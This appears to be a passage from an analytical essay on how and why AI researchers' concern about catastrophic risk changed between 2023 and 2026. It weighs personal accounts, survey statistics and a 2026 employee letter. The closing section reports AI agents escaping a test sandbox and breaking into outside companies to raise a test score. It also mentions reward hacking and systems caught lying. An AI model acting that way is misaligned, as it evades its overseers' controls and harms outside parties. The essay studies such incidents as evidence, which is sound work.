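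Hofstadter is the best example of someone alarmed by more capable systems rather than by a safety argument, though he is not a pure example. He had worried for years about the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to improve themselves and overtake people. He had also seen an interview with Hinton by the time he spoke to Kim, so Hinton's alarm may have added to his own.

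### How much of the concern had been private

Some of the apparent change in 2023 could have come from people who had worried for years and finally said so. Hinton's departure from Google may look like an example, since he said it left him free to speak about the dangers. He told Lazarus that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves.

But self-censorship can't account for much of his change, because he seems to have had little concern to hide before 2023. He said he used to ignore the existential threat, and he went public within a few months of becoming alarmed. In an oral history interview, he told Galanos (2024) that he left because he was old and used the opportunity to warn people. He emphasised the existential threat because many people dismissed it as science fiction but already recognised other dangers. His public statements may therefore give that threat more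 weight than it had in his private worries.

Bengio writes in his essay that before 2023 he felt good about his work and looked away from the dangers, rather than worrying about them privately. Hofstadter is a better example of private fear. He had told Google engineers years earlier that he was terrified, and Mitchell published an account of it in 2019, but the 2023 interview still surprised many people who knew him as a critic of language models.

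Dan Hendrycks called the May 2023 extinction statement a "coming-out", implying that many industry leaders had also been worried in private. As director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, he was in a good position to know, but he had an interest in presenting concern as widespread. The statement revealed nothing new about Bengio or Hinton, who had both voiced their concerns publicly weeks before signing.

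A signature on the statement is easier to interpret than one on the pause letter, because the statement is only about extinction and proposes no policy that a signer might reject. But a signature still doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, or how long they have thought so.

Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers provides indirect evidence of how concern can stay hidden. If most people hold a view but believe that few others do, each has a reason to keep quiet. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

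Survey respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on many topics. They greatly overestimated support for the idea that scale would solve practical problems, and underestimated how many colleagues wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring disciplines. Months before ChatGPT's release, narrow majorities of respondents also agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AGI's development and risks should be a significant priority for language researchers.

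Michael and colleagues warned that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think their field doesn't value it. Catastrophic risk could have been such a topic, in which case a statement with famous signatories would have shown worried researchers that others shared their concern. But researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views of scale without underestimating their fear of AI. They can also rate AGI as a priority because of its benefits, which the survey statement mentioned alongside the risks.

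Hendrycks was talking about industry leaders, who are among the people whose silence matters most and who had more to lose by speaking out. The survey probably missed most of their private views because it sampled academic authors. Only 22% of its respondents worked in industry, and 58% were in the United States.

### How far to trust these accounts

People often misjudge what changed their minds, and these accounts show some signs of unreliable memory. Bengio described his former timeline as 20 to 100 years in the FAQ and as decades to centuries in the essay. He told Remnick that he and his colleagues had expected human-level AI in perhaps 50 years. These answers are roughly compatible, but they suggest that he was reconstructing a vague belief. He was much more consistent about his new estimate of 5 to 20 years.

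Hinton's story of the joke also varies. He told Lazarus that PaLM had explained it. In Rothman's profile, ChatGPT explained a joke about Fox News being an "oxy moron", including the pun on the drug OxyContin. Hinton may have tried two jokes on two systems, or the retellings may have merged them. Fortune (2024) later described a joke as the reason he sounded the alarm, but based this on another magazine's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. In a later conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton left the joke out when he explained what had made him nervous at the beginning of 2023, and cited the idea that digital intelligence might be better than the analog kind.

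Both explanations may be true. He had been thinking about analog and digital computing for some time, and the joke may have been the moment when the comparison began to matter to him. But a reader who knew only about the joke would think that a system's capabilities alone had changed his mind, and one who knew only the conversation with Tyson would think he had reasoned his way there.

Journalists also introduce errors, so Bengio's own writing is better evidence than reporting about him. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and he wrote the August essay partly to explain that he had never said so.

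Selection is a more serious problem. A famous scientist who changes sides is more likely to make news than one who tries ChatGPT and remains unconcerned. LeCun's opinion became well known partly because he disagreed with Bengio and Hinton. A few prominent accounts can show how a change of mind might happen, but not how common each cause was among thousands of less famous researchers. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed some of those researchers, but only ones who had signed the pause letter.

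Researchers also had a motive to credit the technology, because it was the more comfortable explanation. It meant that ignoring the risk had been reasonable until AI suddenly became more powerful, whereas if the old arguments were already convincing, they should have acted years earlier. Hinton told Lazarus that working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time", because the benefits looked certain and the risks distant. He may well be right.

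Bengio criticized himself more harshly, writing that he had been wrong and short-sighted to ignore how people might misuse his research, and that he had paid too little attention to the danger of losing control. He suspected that researchers accept reassuring arguments partly because they need to feel good about their work, and he admitted that his own thinking was probably still biased. He would have had little reason to write this if he had only wanted an excuse.

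Bengio and Hinton also had something to lose. Bengio had built his identity around the belief that his research did good, and he compared changing his mind to learning that he had been building a bomb. Before Hinton went public, his media handler at Google warned him that doing so might overshadow everything else he had achieved, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. Hinton answered that he didn't care about his legacy. At 75 and about to leave his job, he was risking less than a younger researcher would have, but neither man had an obvious professional reason to invent a fear of his own field.

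The dates provide a partial check, because Hinton's March interview and Bengio's signature on the letter show that both had become publicly concerned within about four months of ChatGPT's release, before the extinction statement. TIME quotes Bengio as saying that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. That makes it less likely that one simply persuaded the other, but they had seen many of the same systems, and by the time Bengio said this, he had adopted Hinton's argument about digital computers.

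The most informative detail in either account is that Bengio read a good statement of the risk argument in 2019, understood it and went on working as before. He had no obvious reason to misremember this, since it reflects badly on him, and it is strong evidence that the argument alone was not enough to alarm him. There is no similar evidence about whether the systems alone would have been enough. He had already read Russell's book when he first used ChatGPT, so nobody can know whether he would have become so alarmed without it.

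## October 2023: timelines shortened but extinction estimates did not rise

The third AI Impacts survey collected the views of researchers less famous than Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter after ChatGPT. It ran almost eleven months after ChatGPT came out and more than four months after the extinction statement. Of the researchers contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace and colleagues released the results in January 2024 and published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025. Respondents expected human-level AI much sooner than respondents to the previous survey had fourteen months earlier, but they did not think it more likely to end in catastrophe.

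### How far the dates moved

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | 2050 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. To check whether a few extreme answers had caused this, Grace and colleagues compared trimmed averages, which leave out the highest and lowest answers. The expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shortened by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The wait for FAOL shortened by about 38 years, but only 202 people answered that question in 2022, and the confidence interval runs from 13 to 62 years.

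The FAOL date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, so more than half of the 48-year change only reversed that shift. The dates for a 10% chance were both still a year or two later than in 2016.

Language models are the most likely cause of the shift, judging by which forecasts changed. Respondents' expected wait for an AI-written novel to make the New York Times bestseller list shortened by about 6 years, and the wait for their own job, AI researcher, to be fully automated shortened by about 22. The waits for folding laundry and driving trucks hardly changed. Exceptions to the pattern include surgery, which moved about 6 years closer, and a robot that can outrun people over 5 kilometres, which moved about 3.5 years closer. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was only one year.

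### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent had to name 2047. AI Impacts calculates the date in four steps:

1. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. For each person, the analysts find the smooth curve that best fits the three answers. The curve, a gamma distribution, gives that person's chance of HLMI by any year.
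3. For each year, they average everyone's chances.
4. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that person *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the combined forecast from *N* people is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] ÷ *N*

People who think the event almost impossible strongly influence this average. If 40% of respondents give it no chance by a certain year, the other 60% must give it an average chance of 83% for the combined forecast to reach 50% (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5).

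In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that opinion was split on whether FAOL would happen by 2080 or 2100. One large group thought it was almost certain by then, and another thought it had almost no chance. The 2116 forecast therefore falls between the two groups' views and is few people's best guess. Opinion on HLMI was less polarised.

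A gamma curve generally can't pass through three points exactly, and Adamczewski found that for some respondents it missed one of them badly. But replacing it with a more flexible curve made almost no difference to the combined forecast. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and taking the median changed the forecast substantially, putting the 50% date at 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski applied this method only to the 2023 survey, so it can't show how much opinion had changed.

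The raw answers also show a large gap between HLMI and FAOL, so the averaging didn't create the 69-year gap. Among respondents who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The gap is odd, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they suggest several reasons. People who forecast FAOL had first estimated dates for several occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. From test interviews, Grace and colleagues also suspected that some people thought of physical work only when the question was about occupations, or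 gave the date when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

The forecasts differ by 69 years depending on how the question was worded, so they are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. They are better evidence that researchers' opinions changed, because AI Impacts used the same two wordings in both years and the forecast date moved earlier under each.

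### The answers about danger

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, median | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI does so, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
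| Society should give safety research "more" or "much more" priority | 68% | 70% |
| "Much more" only | 33% | 34% |
| Russell's argument points to a very important problem, or one of the most important | 58% | 54% |
| One of the most important only | 21% | 13% |

None of these measures shows a clear rise. The increase in support for safety research, from 68% to 70%, is smaller than its standard error, which is

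√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 263 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,329) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. That rules out another rise like the 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but those 19 points took six years. At the same pace, support would have grown by fewer than 4 points in fourteen months, and the data are consistent with twice that.

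A similar calculation applies to the two extinction questions. For the risk from any advance in AI, the change was 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the true change could be between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 4. For the risk from people's inability to control AI, the range is from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3. Combining the two questions narrows the range to about 3 points either way, so the average researcher's estimate could have risen from 16% to 19% but did not double.

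The share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell by 10 percentage points, more than four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents also became slightly more optimistic overall. The mean answers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) give an average outlook of 0.39 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), up from 0.29 in 2022.

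Still, some of that fall may come from a difference in who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents reached the end in 2022, against 95% in 2023. The question about the effects of HLMI got 559 answers from 738 respondents in 2022, and 2,704 from 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer it in 2022 would have put the chance below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would have been about 36% that year (0.48 × 559 ÷ 738), slightly lower than in 2023. That assumption is extreme, but a weaker version could explain part of the drop. The same bias would also have inflated the 2022 extinction estimates, which could hide a small rise in 2023.

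The direct questions about extinction are another reason to doubt that fear declined. In 2022, their mean answers were close to the mean for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. In 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but the means for the two direct questions were still 16% and 19%. People who had become much less afraid of extinction should have lowered their answers to all three questions.

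### Why these answers could miss a rise in worry

An earlier date for HLMI gives researchers little reason to change their answers about danger, because they rated its effects on the assumption that it will exist, and the extinction questions repeated from 2022 had no deadline. A new version limited to the next 100 years had a mean answer of 14.4%, but there is no 2022 figure to compare it with. Even that comparison would have been a weak test of whether shorter timelines raise extinction estimates, since both forecast dates for HLMI, 2060 and 2047, fall well within the century.

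A question about extinction risk by 2047 would have been much more revealing. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 forecast gives 50%. If the conditional risk was 16% in both years, roughly the mean answer to the broader extinction question, the risk by 2047 rose from about 5% (0.33 × 0.16) to 8% (0.5 × 0.16). If the conditional risk instead fell from 14% to 9%, as answers to the HLMI question suggest, the risk by 2047 stayed at about 4.5%. The survey results are therefore compatible with the risk by 2047 having risen by half or not at all.

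Support for safety research is hard to compare across years for a different reason. Respondents say whether it should have more priority than it has now, and its current priority may have seemed higher by October 2023, after two open letters had drawn wide attention to the dangers of AI and governments had begun to discuss regulation. A researcher might have wanted safety to receive 10% of AI funding in 2022 and thought it received 2%, then wanted 20% a year later and thought it received 4%. The answer would probably be "much more" both times, although the amount wanted had doubled. The third of respondents who had already chosen "much more" in 2022 had no stronger option to move to.

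### Did only the dates change?

The simplest reading of the survey is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, but not their beliefs about its dangers. Several other answers support this. Respondents did not consider Russell's argument, which AI Impacts presented in the same words as before, more important than in 2022, and the share who ranked it among the field's most important problems fell. 53% thought the argument that AI research by machines would cause runaway progress had at least an even chance of being right, compared with 54% in 2022.

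Respondents also doubted that AI systems would seek power, the most frightening step in the risk argument. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. These answers roughly matched the evidence at the time, since reward hacking had happened often and power-seeking was mostly a prediction.

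AI Impacts also asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Only 35% chose a slower pace, while 38% chose a faster one and 27% the current one. This question and the one about traits were new in 2023, so the answers show what researchers thought after ChatGPT but not whether their views had changed.

Answers to the broader extinction question were about as spread out in 2023 as in 2022. The standard deviation rose from 22 points to 23, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points both times. The spread should have grown more if the average had stayed level because researchers moved in opposite directions, with some reassured by ChatGPT's obedience and others convinced that nobody could control its successors.

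These results are harder to reconcile with the better-arguments explanation than with a capability shock. The HLMI question is insensitive to timelines, but arguments that human-level AI would be hard to control bear directly on the conditional risk it measures. By October 2023, all the main restatements of those arguments for deep learning had been available for more than a year, and newspapers had reported the fears of Hinton and Bengio for months. If these had convinced a large part of the field, estimates of that risk should have risen. A capability shock that raised concern by shortening timelines would have produced much the pattern that AI Impacts found.

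Disclosure alone doesn't explain the shorter timelines, since researchers who were only revealing old fears would have had no reason to bring their forecasts forward by thirteen years. It could still account for some of the signatures on the extinction statement. The survey results don't contradict Bengio's account, because a much shorter timeline can cause alarm even when conditional risk stays the same.

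### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that assume HLMI will be built, because not every researcher accepts that it will, and he thought almost any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

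Katja Grace replied that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers believed in the risk, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Misinformation ranked first among the eleven such scenarios, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, so respondents were able to express more ordinary worries.

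Leading questions would mainly affect the level of the answers. If the wording pushes people towards 5%, it did so in both years and can't explain a change between them. But it could help explain the lack of a change, because people who give whatever number the wording seems to suggest will give the same number again, even if their opinion has changed.

Because the response rate was low, the respondents may not have been representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. She was partly right about seniority. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. Industry researchers were also underrepresented. But seniority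 made little difference to opinion, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

People may also have responded because of their views. Bengio and Hendrycks both took part in 2023 and agreed to let AI Impacts thank them by name. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), one reader suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Paul Christiano answered by working out how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose only 20% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, but they were three times as likely as others to reply. They would then make up about 43% of respondents:

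(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

Christiano thought it implausible that bias in who responded had skewed the results by a factor of three, because the invitation described the subject only as progress in AI. The largest differences between demographic groups were closer to a factor of 1.5, so he thought a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. He also argued that this bias matters less for changes over time, because it affects every round. That holds only if the bias stays the same, and more sceptics like Dietterich may have stayed away in 2023 after a year of publicity about extinction. But their absence would have raised the 2023 figures, so the lack of a rise is more convincing.

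In 2023, AI Impacts also added three conferences and a journal to NeurIPS and ICML as sources of respondents, so some of the difference between rounds could reflect a different population. But 58% of those who opened the 2023 survey had published at one of the original two conferences, and their 50% date for HLMI differed from everyone else's by about three months. For FAOL the difference was about six years, far too small to explain the 48-year change between rounds.

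Grace and colleagues published a comparison of respondents from the original and added conferences only for forecast dates, so it is unclear whether adding conferences lowered the estimates of danger. If 48% of respondents from the original conferences had still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, only 24% of the others could have done so, since 0.58 × 0.48 + 0.42 × 0.24 ≈ 0.38. That difference would be hard to reconcile with Grace and colleagues' statement that the two groups had very similar opinions. Mitchell wanted the survey to include conferences devoted to AI ethics. Their absence limits what we can conclude about AI researchers as a whole, but they were also missing in 2022.

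Small changes in wording can have large effects even within one question. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues replied that even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the shift did not depend on the form of the question. They also tested the effect of an extra example of safety research about biased AI by showing it to half of the respondents, and it made no significant difference. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023 but has not published a similar test of that change.

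Finally, people who answer 5% may not mean it literally. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, guessed that many respondents used it to mean "small chance, don't know". Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

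AI Impacts replied that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they probably weren't all trying to express a tiny risk. Karger's result comes from a single study, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates. These are good reasons to believe that many researchers take the risk seriously, but the median is still not a sensitive measure of change. A researcher whose real estimate rose from 3% to 7% might well have written 5% in both years.

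## 2024 to 2026: did much stronger systems raise concern further?

The years after GPT-4 provide a second test of the capability explanation. If researchers became more worried because ChatGPT and GPT-4 exceeded their expectations, later systems that also exceeded them should have raised their concern again.

The later systems were stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the work reportedly took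 as many as 10,000 AI agents.

Progress was also faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders.

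Forecasters came to expect larger effects from AI, and many more people inside AI companies publicly asked for a way to slow it down. But estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not clearly rise. These estimates are poor evidence of a trend, because none of the surveys below asked researchers the same question about catastrophe before and after the strongest systems appeared.

### Four thousand researchers in the summer of 2024

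AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Even that round could only show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2024, which came long before Mythos.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a larger survey the same year, between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and published the results in March 2026 as *What are AI researchers worried about?* They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4%. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team labelled the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

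| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. It does not contradict AI Impacts' finding that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 5%, because the 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% is a typical researcher's estimate of a probability.

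Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that misinformation will do serious damage. If they all name misinformation as their greatest worry, existential risk will score 0% in the open question, even though their median estimate of extinction risk is 5%. AI Impacts' respondents showed a similar pattern in 2023, expressing more concern about misinformation than about any other scenario on the survey's list.

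The low figure still shows that few researchers were thinking mainly about extinction in mid-2024. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which would outweigh most other worries for anyone who compared risks by expected deaths. Either most researchers don't compare risks this way, or they don't hold the 5% very firmly.

How the team grouped the answers also matters, because someone who feared losing control of AI might have been counted under alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or disempowerment. These labels and existential risk add up to 12%. Because one answer could have several labels, the true share of people with such a worry is between 4% and 12%.

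About half of the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't believe it was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who didn't. This fits the idea that doubts about capability keep some researchers from worrying about catastrophe. But 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment, so that belief is far from enough to make either one a researcher's main worry.

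The two research teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's team had a much lower response rate than its own and left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have produced that figure. The main limit of the 2024 survey for this question is that it had no earlier round to compare with, and neither team's criticism affects that.

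### The same forecasters, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It measures opinion in machine learning less directly than the AI Impacts survey does, but it can survey the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

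The institute twice asked how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New respondents can't have caused these increases, though they might have caused changes in the AI Impacts surveys.

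The shift was small, though. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down. The scale also measures importance rather than danger. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Their timelines were not especially short. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

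The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Treating the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is

- 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is about ten years later than the 2047 date that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. It doesn't follow that researchers' timelines have lengthened, because the panel includes many people from outside AI research and the question depends on when they will agree with one another.

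The panel may have been slow to adjust. One question was about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours.

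LEAP's next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe directly caused by AI if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the estimates that make no assumption about progress.

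| Assumption about progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows how a sudden advance in capabilities could raise concern without any new argument. For example, a forecaster might accept the 2% and 10% figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, consider only these two scenarios. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the forecaster raises that chance to 50% after seeing new systems, the total risk becomes 6%.

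According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count, since some expected smaller ones to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller event, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050.

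It is unknown whether the panel has become more worried about catastrophe, because the institute didn't compare these risk estimates with earlier ones. The 5% by 2100 matches the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or a similar loss of power within a hundred years. But LEAP's definition includes disasters far less severe than extinction and excludes a loss of power in which few people die. The match gives no sign of a large rise in concern, but with such different definitions it can't rule one out.

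### What the signers of the July letter said

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work.

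The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown. They also didn't mention extinction, so signing this letter shows less fear than signing the 2023 statement, though it commits the signer to a more specific account of the danger.

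Many signers added personal comments, and the most common theme among the dozen featured on the letter's page is the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had worked in AI for a decade and was still surprised every few months, even though she kept revising her predictions. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI recalled that only four years passed between people's first experience of an AI that understood language and breakthroughs in mathematics.

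These comments are the closest match to a capability shock in this period, and they come from people who already knew the field extremely well. They also suggest that someone who revised their timeline after GPT-4 can still underestimate how quickly AI will advance, and be shocked again.

Leo Gao of OpenAI relied more on an argument, comparing the point at which AI can create better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The idea of AI creating better AI goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. If more researchers now find it persuasive, that is probably because they see AI doing more of their work. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code.

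John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which fits the disclosure explanation. Signing was also safer than speaking out had been in earlier years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, so its employees weren't defying their employer by signing. Part of the difference between 2023 and 2026 may therefore be in what people felt free to say.

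Support for slowing down may also have grown outside the companies. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, whereas 35% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 chose a slower pace. The comparison is only suggestive, because AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress in general would make respondents most optimistic. A researcher could have welcomed faster progress in medicine and still wanted to halt the most advanced models.

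### When systems misbehave

Observed misbehaviour, meaning something harmful or deceptive that a system has done although nobody wanted it to, became more prominent as a third kind of evidence in these years. It differs from capability results, which concern what a system can do, and from arguments, which concern what a system might do and why. For example, an AI that breaks into a computer shows a capability, and it also misbehaves if it was supposed to leave that computer alone.

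In the two-factor formula, news of a capability mainly affects estimates of the timeline, but news of misbehaviour directly affects estimates of the conditional risk because it is evidence about whether people can control the systems they build.

In the best-known case, which OpenAI revealed a week before the July letter, the company's own AI agents escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This is reward hacking on a far larger scale than the simulated claw that only seemed to grab a ball. It also gives some support to the claim, which rested mostly on theory in 2022, that capable systems will seek access and resources as a means to other ends.

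The incident supports the later steps of the risk argument much less than the earlier ones. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was close to the task they had been given, and a high score on one test is a short-term goal. An incident like this doesn't show that a model would behave well for months to pursue a hidden goal.

Some researchers cite such incidents as reasons for concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting that superintelligence would arrive within a few years, told The New York Times that people were catching AI systems in lies. Prospect quotes him as saying that the systems probably knew their statements were false, and that nobody had told them to lie or meant to train them to. But he was already among the most worried people in the field, so the lies confirmed his view rather than changing it.

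Altman called the July break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But when he later explained why AI might need to be paced, he spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new levels of capability. He seems to have been as concerned about what the agents could do as about their doing it without being asked.

The break-in was even more recent for the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, yet none of the twelve featured comments opens with it. Dawn Song of Meta came closest, citing tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, but those tests measure capability. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment would fall behind as new models arrived every couple of weeks. The signers may have been drafting and circulating the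 letter well before OpenAI's announcement, which would explain the omission.

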